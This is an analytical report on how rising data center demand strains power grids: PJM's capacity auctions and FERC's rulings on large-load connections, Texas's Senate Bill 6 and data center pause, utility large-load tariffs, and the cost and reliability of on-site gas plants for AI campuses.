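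Studying power plants and large customers together could help developers who pair a data center with a new plant and now face separate studies. It also ties more projects together, so if a large data center withdrew, costs could change for power plants in the same group. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, Miller (2026) argues that the combined queue would slow both new generation and customer connections. Miller directs transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, a trade group for companies that buy power, the customers the plan is supposed to help.

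PJM asked for 60 days of public comment and a decision within 120, which would put FERC's order in mid-March 2027.

In a separate filing the same day, PJM asked for rules that would require data centers to stay connected through specified grid disturbances. On July 22, a routine transmission fault had led data centers drawing nearly 3.9 GW to switch to their own generators, the largest such event in PJM's history, according to PJM (2026). A sudden loss of demand on that scale leaves power plants producing too much power, which disturbs voltage and frequency far beyond the area.

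### How PJM buys capacity

Faster studies do not help much if the region lacks power plants. PJM relies on its capacity market to provide them. Suppliers promise to be available during a future delivery year (June through May) and receive a fixed payment on top of what they earn from selling electricity.

PJM forecasts peak demand and works out how much capacity it needs to keep the risk of a shortage acceptably low. It then takes offers from power plants, batteries and customers that agree to reduce their use. It measures each offer in unforced capacity, which is the size of the resource adjusted for how much PJM expects it to contribute when the grid is short of power. For example, if PJM credits a 1,000 MW plant at 75%, the plant can sell 750 MW.

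PJM accepts the cheapest capacity offers first. Every accepted supplier receives the same price, set where supply meets a demand curve that raises the price when capacity is scarce. The companies that serve retail customers pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to them. A cap and a floor have limited the price since 2025, and FERC extended them in April 2026 at roughly $325 and $175 per megawatt-day.

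The auction for 2027/2028 left PJM 6,623 MW short of its reliability requirement at a price of $333.44, the cap at the time. The next auction, held from June 30 to July 7, 2026, for 2028/2029, ended 6,831 MW short at $325, even though PJM accepted every offer it could use under the cap. The shortfall leaves less protection against extreme weather and plant failures, but it does not make blackouts in 2028 certain, because the requirement includes a reserve.

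Electricity demand is rising faster than supply. PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for about 30 GW of that growth. One utility, AES Ohio, expects new load to nearly triple its peak by 2032. Older plants have closed, and new ones take years to get through the interconnection queue.

The auctions have also given developers little time to respond. PJM is supposed to hold each one three years before the delivery year, but long delays, which FERC commissioner David Rosner traces to a 2016 complaint, have forced it to run auctions close together to catch up. The July 2026 auction came less than two years before its delivery year. A high price at that stage can keep an old plant open or speed up one that is nearly finished, but it can't get a new gas plant built in time.

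The price cap may make the problem worse by reducing the incentive to build new plants. PJM argued that the capped price would still encourage existing plants to stay while protecting customers from unnecessarily high prices, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). That argument is fairly strong for these two auctions, given the short notice, but it would be weaker for an auction held three years ahead.

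High capacity prices do little to discourage AI companies. At $325 per megawatt-day, capacity for 431 MW costs about $51 million a year (431 × $325 × 365), before any charge for reserves, while the 100,000 chips in the cluster cost billions. Households pay the same capacity price, though they did not cause the growth in demand.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, measured this effect by rerunning the auctions without data center demand. It estimates that data centers added about $23 billion to capacity costs in the three auctions that PJM ran in 2024 and 2025, or nearly half of the total. The true effect could be smaller, because the method holds supply constant and some plants might have closed if demand had stayed flat. Much of the money went to existing plants. Still, PJM told FERC in August 2026 that its other customers "should not be exposed to the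 price impacts" of large loads that fail to bring enough supply.

### Can PJM make a data center wait?

In most of PJM, the local utility arranges the wires and the regional market is supposed to supply the generation, so a capacity shortage in the auction does not by itself stop a data center from connecting. During PJM's talks with its members in 2025, the monitor proposed a queue that would hold back data centers and other large loads until the necessary plants and lines were in place, but PJM's board chose other measures.

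On November 25, 2025, the monitor filed a complaint with FERC. It asked FERC to rule that PJM may refuse transmission service to large loads it cannot serve reliably, and to have PJM's tariff say so explicitly. NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM LL Complaint* (2026), a summary of the case, notes that the monitor wanted the reliability test to cover generation as well as transmission. The monitor argued that PJM already had a duty to provide reliable service, and that connecting data centers without enough capacity would degrade service for everyone else.

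FERC denied the complaint on March 23, 2026. Whoever files a complaint under section 206 must prove that the existing rules are unlawful, and FERC found that the monitor had not done so. It cited the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which require PJM to calculate how much capacity it needs and identify any shortfall, but not to fix it.

Consumer advocates from Pennsylvania, Maryland, Illinois, Delaware and Ohio had supported the complaint, saying that unless PJM could refuse connection requests, its review of them was little more than a rubber stamp. RTO Insider reports that power producers, utilities and data center companies opposed it. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club also opposed it because they thought the request was too vague and would interfere with state authority. Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro agreed that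 PJM lacked a way to manage the growth but did not want it to ration connections. He preferred faster construction and incentives for data centers to cut their power use. PJM did not ask for the power to refuse connections, and told FERC that the complaint was an attempt to narrow its options.

FERC's denial left PJM without a clear right to turn away a data center on the grounds that the region had too few power plants. FERC did not rule out such a right, and PJM could propose one under section 205, where it would need to show only that the new rule was reasonable. FERC stressed that its decision was "unrelated to the gravity of the issues" and said that other cases were addressing them. PJM's board had already decided to buy more capacity and, in an emergency, to cut power to some customers first.

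### The backstop procurement

In January 2026 the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states called for a one-time purchase of new capacity by September. PJM's first plan, in April, aimed for March 2027. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, said this "does not fit" what the governors and the White House had asked for, according to E&E News' *FERC presses on with closely watched data center rulemaking*. PJM then sped up its schedule and on July 31 asked FERC to approve a Reliability Backstop Procurement that would open on September 30.

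The backstop is meant to get new plants built. PJM would sign contracts for up to 15 years, while the regular auction covers one delivery year at a time. It would pay a weighted average of up to $555 per megawatt-day, about 70% more than the regular auction's cap. New power plants, storage and agreements to reduce demand could all compete. If data centers arranged their own new capacity privately, PJM would subtract that capacity from the amount it had to buy. At the maximum price, filling the whole 6,831 MW gap would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or nearly $21 billion over 15 years.

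PJM planned to bill the companies that serve retail customers and let each state decide how much of the cost data centers should bear. According to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026), PJM said the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts. PJM could direct the wholesale charge toward areas where data centers were growing, but it had no power over retail bills.

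The question of how to divide wholesale costs delayed the plan. On September 29, the day before bidding was due to open, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months to settle certain issues. PJM emphasized the acceptance. Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026) calls the decision a partial approval and identifies cost allocation as FERC's main concern. The suspension pushed the start of bidding back to March 2027, a date Swett had criticized in April.

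PJM filed an amended version on October 29. Bidding would run from March 1 to March 28, 2027, with results on May 10. PJM would now divide the cost among zones by how much their large loads are forecast to grow from the summer 2026 peak to 2028/2029, so a zone with many new data centers would pay more. A supplier that left PJM would remain responsible for its share, and some municipal utilities and cooperatives would lose an earlier right to opt out, according to PJM (2026).

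By then the shortage looked smaller. Utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads, so analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that PJM might need as little as 630 MW, Howland reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). That would be a cut of about 91% and would lower the maximum cost to roughly $128 million a year.

PJM depends on utilities to tell it which large loads are coming, and in 2026 it began to require more evidence. Utilities had to report whether customers had signed contracts and ask them whether they had made duplicate requests elsewhere. Near-term forecasts needed firm commitments (PJM, 2026). If the Jefferies figure is right, much of the 6,831 MW shortfall came from data centers that will not arrive by 2028, though some may be delayed rather than canceled. Customers will still pay the price that the July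 auction set using the earlier forecast.

### The registry, new capacity and interim service

PJM's other main proposal, filed on August 13, would have dealt with data centers that came online before enough new capacity was available. It would have applied to new loads of at least 50 MW that began service after June 1, 2027. To identify them, PJM wanted a Large Load Registry listing each site's location, opening date, peak demand, expected growth and backup generation. State regulators, utilities, FERC and the market monitor could see the confidential entries, and PJM would publish totals.

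The registry would also record how much new capacity each customer had secured. Under a rule called "bring your own new capacity," a data center could build or contract for power plants, batteries or other resources. PJM required the capacity to be new to prevent companies from relabeling plants that already served the region. The new capacity's owner generally had to offer it in PJM's auctions for 10 years in a row and accept whatever price resulted. A data center could combine several resources, and several data centers could share one large plant, as long as nobody counted the same megawatt twice.

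Any demand without such capacity, or a share of the backstop, would fall under the Interim Resource Adequacy Service. If the 431 MW cluster secured 300 MW of new capacity, the remaining 131 MW would be subject to cuts. It could run normally most of the time. Power Magazine describes the order in which PJM would have acted when reserves ran low:

1. Use all available generation and call on customers that reduce demand in response to prices
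2. Cut non-firm power transfers and, where possible, non-firm transmission service
3. Reduce the uncovered demand of new large loads
4. Call on other customers that are paid to cut their use before an emergency
5. Move to the existing emergency procedures

PJM would have assigned a reduction to each affected zone but would not have chosen which data centers to cut. States and local distributors would have divided each zone's reduction among customers, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. Customers that reduced their use could have been compensated at up to half the standard penalty rate PJM charges capacity suppliers that fail to deliver.

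PJM also planned to leave uncovered new demand out of the capacity auction, starting with the 2029/2030 delivery year. This would have protected other customers from the higher prices that such demand causes. Because PJM would not have bought capacity for this demand, the data centers would have borne more of the risk of a shortage. Developers who wanted to avoid that risk would have had a strong reason to pay for new plants.

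### Why FERC rejected the plan

On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected the interim service and the rules on new capacity. It said the curtailment plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, as Howland reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). FERC kept two small parts of the filing, according to *Strike Two* (2026) in the trade publication Marcellus Drilling News.

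The jurisdictional objection is understandable because, although PJM had let the states choose which customers to cut, the states would have had to carry out cuts that a federally regulated tariff imposed on one class of retail customers. The plan also risked discrimination because it treated customers differently depending on when they arrived. A 100 MW data center that opened in May 2027 would have kept ordinary service, while an identical one that opened that July could have lost power first.

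FERC's June order asked PJM for new services for data centers that can reduce their use, but those services are for customers "willing and able" to accept limits on transmission. The interim service would have applied to any new large load without enough capacity, whether it agreed or not. PJM can probably still offer a discount or an earlier connection in exchange for flexibility, and Fast Energization includes services of that kind. FERC's reading of the law makes it much harder for PJM to require reductions on the grounds that the region has too few power plants.

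The October decision also makes the monitor's approach look less promising. Keeping a data center from connecting at all would affect retail service even more than cutting its power for a few hours, so a new PJM proposal would probably face the same objection. State commissions and legislatures do not face that objection and can make curtailment or new generation a condition of retail service, within the limits of their own laws.

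## What did Texas and other states do with their power over connections?

Texas made curtailment a condition of service for new data centers more than a year before FERC rejected PJM's attempt to do the same. Texas alone sets the connection rules for ERCOT's grid, so its legislature could act without intruding on another regulator's authority. In August 2026 the governor halted approvals for large data centers. Commissions in Ohio, Indiana and Virginia relied on a milder tool, the contract that a large customer must sign.

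### Senate Bill 6

Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. It applies to customers that request 75 MW or more at one site. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke calls the bill the legal foundation for the stricter oversight that followed.

A developer must pay at least $100,000 for the first study of its request. For the 431 MW cluster, that is about $230 per megawatt, too little to discourage anyone. To join ERCOT's first group study, a developer also had to post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or about $21.6 million for the same cluster. Jessie Horn, a lawyer for the Public Utility Commission of Texas, called the security an incentive to ask for the right amount of power, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

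Developers must also tell the utility about any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change, delay or drop this one. This should expose companies that ask several utilities to supply a single data center, a practice that is one reason queues fill with demand that never appears. But the rule covers only requests within Texas, so a company choosing between sites in Texas and Ohio doesn't have to disclose its Ohio request.

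The law's curtailment duties apply to large customers that connect after December 31, 2025. These customers must install equipment that lets the utility cut their power when ERCOT orders rotating outages. In an emergency, ERCOT can also direct sites with substantial backup generation to run it or draw less power from the grid. Identical data centers therefore face different duties depending on when they connect. FERC objected to this kind of unequal treatment in PJM's plan but cannot do so in ERCOT.

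Senate Bill 6 also limits co-location. If a data center attaches to an existing power plant, ERCOT must still be able to call on that plant to supply other customers in an emergency. ERCOT's chief executive told a Texas House committee that this restriction covers only plants that existed before September 1, 2025 (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). This gives developers a reason to build new plants instead of using existing ones.

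### Studying requests in batches

Texas utilities used to study each large customer's connection request separately. By June 2026 ERCOT was tracking more than 438 GW of requests, nearly 89% of it from data centers, and separate studies could not show which projects the grid could serve together. That month the utility commission approved a process in which ERCOT studies many projects at once, starting with a group called Batch Zero.

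Each project in the study receives an annual allocation of power for 2028 through 2032. The 431 MW cluster might get 100 MW in 2028, for example, and the rest by 2031. The study also gives the amount developers must pay and the transmission lines ERCOT needs to serve all the projects. Projects that already had capacity from earlier studies, which ERCOT calls "base load," keep it, while the others compete for what remains. There is also a path for customers who let ERCOT curtail their use, Utility Dive reports.

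To qualify, a project needed an existing engineering study. Its developer also had to submit a dynamic model, a computer simulation of how the site would behave during a grid disturbance, by July 10. Vegas gave the preliminary results as of July 28:

| Status | Projects | Power requested |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW |
| Eligible, category undecided | 49 | 25 GW |
| Eligible for an allocation | 127 | 114 GW |
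| Excluded, no dynamic model | 47 | 20 GW |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW |

The total is 498 GW, more than the 474 GW queue that news outlets reported a few days later. About 59% of the requested power failed to qualify, and only 13% is in the base load category. *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026) also gives 65 GW as the amount most likely to be built by 2032.

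ERCOT reviewed 290 dynamic models from surviving applications and found only about 18% acceptable on the first try. It gave developers 24 days to fix any problems or lose their place.

ERCOT planned to deliver the Batch Zero results by April 9, 2027, and to publish a final transmission plan that fall. It would open applications for the next batch in the summer of 2027, so a developer that missed Batch Zero faced a wait of about a year to apply again.

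### The governor's August order

Governor Abbott had spent years courting data centers, and in November 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" at an event with Google. By the following summer he was in a close race for reelection, and rural communities were objecting to the projects' demand for power and water. On June 10 he told the utility commission to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). The commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, replied in July with a list of steps already under way and asked the legislature for more authority.

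On August 3 Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center in the connection process before letting any more move forward. The same day, ERCOT suspended the Batch Zero classifications due that Friday and stopped approving large data centers and cryptocurrency mines to energize, the last step before a site can draw power.

The order left several groups alone:

- Data centers that were already operating, as the law firm Linklaters notes
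- Factories and other large customers that are not data centers or cryptocurrency mines
- Sites of 25 to 75 MW, which had to answer the audit but could connect in the meantime

ERCOT (2026) had counted 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines of that size in April, with a combined demand of about 8.8 GW.

A data center with its own power plant and no grid connection also needed nothing from ERCOT. Abbott narrowed that gap on September 21, when he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) in a letter to issue no permits to data center projects until the audits were complete. TCEQ issues the air permits that gas turbines need and stormwater permits for construction sites. Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, describes the letter as strengthening the moratorium.

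The permit freeze was incomplete and brief. Some construction permits kept going through TCEQ's automated filing system until two advocacy groups noticed in October. TCEQ then suspended 17 approvals and required paper applications. Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative. Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, reports that his office told TCEQ ten days later that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and that the agency was issuing permits again by November 16, although ERCOT had not yet published its findings. One of the first was an air permit for a gas plant of about 750 MW to serve a SpaceX data center.

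### How much capacity did the pause delay?

In the first week, the research firm BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). *Texas Governor Orders Data Center Moratorium* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, warned that the order would cause problems for projects under construction and disrupt contracts that developers had already signed.

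Critics of the industry doubted that the order would do much. Hinojosa said the pause "could be for one day," and Adrian Shelley, the Texas director of the consumer group Public Citizen, called it "another Band-Aid." KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that the order could delay about 300 large data centers but did not cover many other projects.

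ERCOT's own figures support the doubters on the amount of capacity, but not on the length of the pause. Through the end of 2026, only 17 large data centers and cryptocurrency mines had finished every other step and were waiting for approval to energize. They planned to reach a combined demand of 6,608 MW over about five years. At an even pace, they would add about 1,300 MW in the first year (6,608 ÷ 5), roughly the size of Amazon's New Carlisle campus. The true figure could be higher, because a company with finished buildings and chips may want most of its power early, or lower, because some of the 17 were not due to start until later in the year.

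ERCOT tied its pause to the audit, so those sites would have to wait until at least December 10, more than four months after the order. That is a serious delay for a finished data center full of expensive chips. Statewide, the pause probably held back one or two gigawatts, a small fraction of 49.8 GW, for a few months.

Projects further back in line lost less time. Pillsbury explains that on August 20 the commission let ERCOT continue processing them during the audit. ERCOT had asked to make conditional classifications by August 31 instead of final ones by August 7, and the law firm Baker Botts confirms that ERCOT sent the conditional classifications to utilities. ERCOT did not ask to move the April 2027 deadline for results, though it said it might need to later.

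ERCOT also kept projects with 2027 start dates on schedule. A large customer cannot start receiving grid power until a quarterly study shows that the grid will remain stable, and a project normally needs its final classification to enter that study. ERCOT asked the commission to waive this requirement so that six large loads totaling 1,959 MW could still start in the first quarter of 2027. As many as 17 others, with 6,874 MW, could start in the second quarter.

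ERCOT had already planned to verify Batch Zero projects over the following months, and Chad Seely, a senior vice president at ERCOT, said Abbott's request moved the check earlier. The order mainly added a halt on energizing, which was a poor way to deal with speculation because it affected the 17 developers who had done the most to prove their projects were real. The 274 GW of projects without a qualifying study had no approval to lose.

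The pause may still have lasting effects. It delayed ERCOT's long-term demand forecast, which planners use to judge whether the state will have enough power plants. Lenders also learned that a governor could stop a completed project with a letter, and they may charge for that risk even if no governor does it again.

### What the audit asked

ERCOT split the work into two reviews. In the first, it checked whether each large project met the rules for Batch Zero. Developers had satisfied many of those rules with signed statements, and ERCOT could now ask for proof, such as purchase orders for equipment, construction contracts and a binding agreement with the company that would use the power. It also planned to inspect some sites that were due to start soon. A project that failed the review or did not respond would lose its place in Batch Zero.

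The second review covered water use, tax breaks, ownership and effects on nearby communities. It included the 25 to 75 MW sites.

By November 5, ERCOT had received responses from 433 of 465 projects, or 93%. Earlier in the year, only 28 companies answered a state survey that asked for similar information about water and electricity use. The comparison is imperfect because the two surveys went to different groups, but the threat of losing a grid connection was probably a strong reason to reply.

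ERCOT had not published its findings by early December. On December 4, KWBU's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that ERCOT was asking developers for permission to release their answers. Its two reports were due on December 10, and the utility commission planned to discuss them on December 17. Until then, nobody outside the process knew how many projects the audit would remove.

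### Moratoriums after the election

Hinojosa campaigned on pausing new data center permits until the legislature passed protections for residents. She takes office on January 19, 2027, and can then replace Abbott's directives and choose the chairs of the utility commission and TCEQ. A law would take longer, since bills that pass in the spring generally take effect on September 1. Since winning, she has tried to reassure businesses, so the scope of any new pause is uncertain.

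New York acted before Texas. In July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order creating a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that cloud and AI companies use. *Texas governor pauses new data center development pending audits* (Arevalo, 2026) calls it the first such statewide moratorium. The Texas order probably mattered more to frontier compute because Texas is on course to overtake Virginia as the world's largest data center market.

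Both cases show that a governor can stop connections quickly. But a moratorium sorts projects poorly, because it treats a company with a finished building much like a speculator with an option on land.

### How a large-load tariff works

A large-load tariff is a set of rates and contract terms, approved by the state utility commission, for customers above a certain size. The utility has to build substations and lines before a data center opens. If the customer then uses half the power it requested or never arrives, other customers may have to pay for the unused equipment. The tariff makes each large customer promise to pay, which separates those likely to use the power they request from those who are not.

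Most of these tariffs have four protections:

- **Minimum payment:** The customer pays for a set share of the power it reserved, even if it uses less.
- **Contract length:** The commitment lasts for a decade or more, so the utility has time to recover its costs.
- **Collateral:** A customer with weak finances provides cash or a bank guarantee that the utility can claim if it stops paying.
- **Exit fee:** A customer that leaves early pays a lump sum toward the remaining costs.

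AEP Ohio's 2025 tariff requires a new data center to pay for at least 85% of the power it reserves, for up to 12 years including a four-year ramp-up period. The data center must also show that it can afford the commitment.

Suppose a developer reserves 500 MW and the data center, once fully open, reaches a monthly peak of only 200 MW. Assume that AEP charges $8 a month to deliver each kilowatt of peak demand, a round number for illustration and not its actual rate. The customer buys the electricity itself separately. The delivery bill works out as follows:

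- Minimum demand: 500 MW × 85% = 425 MW
- Bill based on actual use: 200,000 kW × $8 = $1.6 million a month
- Bill under the tariff: 425,000 kW × $8 = $3.4 million a month
- Payment for unused capacity: $1.8 million a month, or $21.6 million a year

Under AEP's previous 60% minimum, the bill would have been $2.4 million a month. The new tariff therefore more than doubles the monthly penalty for overestimating, from $0.8 million to $1.8 million. A customer that peaks at 425 MW or more pays nothing extra, which leaves some room for honest mistakes.

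A developer that never opens the data center would owe the full $3.4 million a month, or about $326 million over the eight years after the ramp-up. If the exit fee equaled three years of minimum bills, leaving would cost about $122 million. In Texas, by comparison, the security for a 500 MW project in Batch Zero is $25 million.

Other states have chosen similar terms. Indiana's commission approved a tariff for Indiana Michigan Power in February 2025 with an 80% minimum and a 12-year term after a ramp-up of up to five years. Virginia's commission ordered 14-year contracts for Dominion Energy's largest new customers, starting in 2027. These customers must pay for at least 85% of their reserved transmission and distribution capacity and 60% of their reserved generation. Dominion builds power plants as well as lines, so its other customers could end up paying for both if a data center isn't there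 to use them.

### What Ohio's tariff screened out

AEP Ohio's moratorium on new requests protected the grid but did not show which projects were serious. The tariff that replaced it cut the 38 GW queue to 5.6 GW of signed contracts by February 2026.

The signed contracts amount to 15% of the original requests, close to the 13% of Texas requests that qualified as base load. The measures differ, and the match may be partly luck. Still, in both states, under different rules, only about one in seven requested gigawatts came with a substantial commitment.

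Some of the projects Ohio screened out could now be in the Texas queue, since Texas does not require developers to disclose requests in other states. A tariff can therefore shorten one utility's list without reducing the national total of requests by the same amount.

A tariff is unlikely to drive away the companies that build frontier compute. At the illustrative rate, the minimum bill for 500 MW is about $41 million a year, which, like PJM's capacity charges, is small compared with the cost of the chips. A large AI company with a firm plan can easily accept those terms, and it may get its connection sooner once speculative requests leave the queue. The tariff gives such a company a reason to reserve only the capacity it expects to use, but it does not let the commission choose between two companies that are both willing to pay.

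## Can developers generate their own power instead?

A data center that runs on its own power plant and stays off the grid needs no utility load study or large-load tariff. xAI showed that this could work in 2024, when it started its Memphis cluster on rented gas generators. By late 2026, developers had announced more than 115 GW of gas plants for American data centers, of which 4.9 GW was running, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). The figures come from Cleanview, a research firm that tracks projects through permits and satellite images.

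### How an on-site plant works

S&P Global reports that more than 80% of the on-site generation developers have announced would run on natural gas. A pipeline feeds a row of engines or turbines, each of which turns a generator. Transformers and switchgear (switches that combine and protect circuits) carry the output to the data center, while a control system starts and stops units as demand changes. A utility supplies power from many plants across a region, so it can lose one with little disruption.

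The machines differ mainly in how they turn gas into electricity. An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to drive a generator. An industrial turbine works the same way but runs cooler, which makes it cheaper to maintain and slower to start. A combined-cycle plant uses the turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, and gets 50–80% more electricity from the same fuel. Reciprocating engines have pistons, like car engines. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

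Most of the figures below come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The cost of a combined-cycle plant comes from *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026).

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Cold start to full output | Installed cost per kW | Time to get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
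| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 5–10 minutes | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | About 20 minutes | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | About 10 minutes | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | Not published | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install after delivery |
| Large combined-cycle plant | Hundreds of MW | 30 minutes or more | About $2,000 | Several years' wait, then about 2 years to build |

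Large combined-cycle plants are the most efficient, converting more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity. Fuel cells convert roughly half, and turbines without the steam stage convert between a third and 40%.

Trailer-mounted turbines are the fastest option. GE Vernova, the largest American turbine maker, says it can install its 35 MW trailer model in 14 days, according to Thomas's Cleanview survey, *Bypassing the Grid*. Developers who can find one to rent also avoid the wait for a factory slot.

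Developers tend to buy whatever generating equipment is available. Socrates South, a plant that the pipeline company Williams is building for Meta in Ohio, combines 30 machines of four models. This mix will complicate maintenance for as long as the plant runs.

Solar panels with batteries need neither gas nor an air permit for burning it, but nobody has run a large AI site on them. The developer Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials operate a small one in Nevada with 12 MW of solar and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, with the grid as backup, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026). A 500 MW site would need 7,000 megawatt-hours of storage to run through 14 hours of darkness, about 110 times as much as the Nevada site has, and more to cover cloudy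 days.

### How much to install for 500 MW

The American grid delivers power about 99.93% of the time, so an average customer loses it for about six hours a year. An isolated plant has to match that reliability with machines that all need maintenance and occasionally break.

Suppose a developer wants to serve a steady 500 MW with 30 MW turbines. Seventeen of them are enough (17 × 30 = 510 MW). Assume that each is ready to run 95% of the time and that one turbine's outage doesn't affect the others. All 17 would then be ready at once only 42% of the time (0.95 to the 17th power). With *n* turbines installed, the chance of having enough is:

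P(at least 17 ready) = sum over k from 17 to n of C(n, k) × 0.95^k × 0.05^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k turbines out of n. Each spare helps a great deal:

| Turbines installed | Capacity | Chance that at least 17 are ready | Hours short per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 510 MW | 41.8% | 5,097 |
| 20 | 600 MW | 98.4% | 139 |
| 21 | 630 MW | 99.7% | 28 |
| 22 | 660 MW | 99.94% | 5 |

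The developer therefore needs about 660 MW of capacity to serve a 500 MW load as reliably as the grid. At the prices above, the extra 160 MW costs $270–320 million. Scaled up to 500 MW, Pandey and colleagues' designs for a 200 MW site need 675 MW with turbines of this size or 715 MW with 11 MW engines. Hot weather reduces a turbine's output, so a site in the Southwest would need more capacity.

The same arithmetic explains why developers have mostly avoided the largest and most efficient turbines. Two 400 MW units could carry the load, but under the same assumptions the site would need four, totaling 1,600 MW, to match the grid's reliability.

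Real projects often install more capacity than the example suggests. Socrates South has 306 MW of equipment to deliver 200 MW. Amazon's planned GW Ranch campus in West Texas has a permit for up to 7.65 GW to deliver 5 GW, according to Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*. Both totals are 53% above the power to be delivered. Spare units don't help when a failure, such as a break in the gas line, stops every unit at once.

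Some AI companies have responded by lowering their reliability targets. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of Meta's own AI data centers aim for 99% uptime, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year, and have no backup generators. In the example, that target would reduce the number of turbines needed by only one. The larger saving comes from leaving out the backup diesel generators, which cost about $1 million per megawatt.

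### Why gas plants need batteries

Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) describe in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* how the power used for AI training can drop from full to nearly idle within a fraction of a second, because thousands of chips pause and resume together. On a large grid, the spinning mass of hundreds of generators absorbs the change. On an isolated site, the same swing can strain the turbines' shafts and push the frequency far enough from normal to trip equipment. Batteries respond in milliseconds, so they can take up the difference while the turbines run steadily.

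Batteries also supply power when a turbine fails, until a spare starts. The chief financial officer of Liberty Energy, which builds these plants, said in July 2026 that battery power averages half of gas capacity across the company's data center clients. For the 660 MW plant, that would mean 330 MW of batteries. Meta's planned 350 MW plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, will have nearly as much battery power as gas, but the batteries could carry the full load for less than two hours, so the plant still needs spare generators.

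On an isolated site, batteries, solar panels and fuel cells may not deliver enough current during a short circuit to open a circuit breaker. An engine or turbine delivers five to ten times its normal current, and that surge trips the breaker. Batteries, solar panels and fuel cells connect through power electronics, which limit them to 1.2 to 2 times their normal current. Builders can add synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that supply the missing surge, at extra cost.

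### What a year of delay costs

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. A data center that draws a steady 1 GW uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, which costs $438 million at $50 per megawatt-hour and $876 million at $100.

The chips cost far more. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) puts the 1.2 GW Stargate campus OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, at well over $40 billion, a figure that traces to Oracle's purchase of NVIDIA chips for the site. That is about $33 billion per gigawatt, or $6.7 billion a year if the chips last five years.

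The firmest revenue figure comes from a September 2025 contract in which Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing in Vineland, New Jersey. Thomas calculates that this is $11.6 million per megawatt a year. SemiAnalysis estimated a similar $10–12 million per megawatt for AI cloud companies in general.

| Item, for 1 GW | Per year |
|---|---|
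| Electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour | $0.44 billion |
| Electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour | $0.88 billion |
| Chips, spread over five years | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue lost in a year's delay | $11.6 billion |

One year of revenue, $11.6 billion, would cover the extra $438 million a year for about 26 years. That comparison overstates the case for on-site power if the company hasn't bought its chips yet, because it also avoids paying for them during the delay. Subtracting the cost of the chips and the more expensive electricity leaves about $4 billion, before buildings and staff, which would still cover the extra cost for nine years. If the chips have already arrived and sit idle, the loss is closer to $11.6 billion minus the cost of the electricity they would have used.

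Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an isolated 1 GW site costs about $5 billion, and that an AI developer selling access to its models could earn $100 billion per gigawatt a year, enough to pay for the plant in under three weeks. To earn that much, the developer would have to sell nearly all of its computing at current prices, but it also needs much of that computing for research and training. At the Microsoft contract's price, paying for the plant would take about five months of revenue. At either rate of revenue, a developer has good reason to build the plant if doing so lets it start a year sooner.

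Developers also want certainty about when power will arrive. A utility may promise 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029, often without a penalty. Contracts for on-site power more often make the supplier pay for late delivery, but waiting for permits or turbines can still delay the project.

### How much is running

Cleanview's total has grown quickly. Developers had announced 56 GW in the first edition of Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* in early 2026, about 90 GW by June and more than 115 GW by the autumn. The latest figures break down as follows:

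- **Operating:** 4.9 GW, or about 4%
- **Under construction:** 15.8 GW, or about 14%
- **Announced or permitted only:** roughly 94 GW, or 82%

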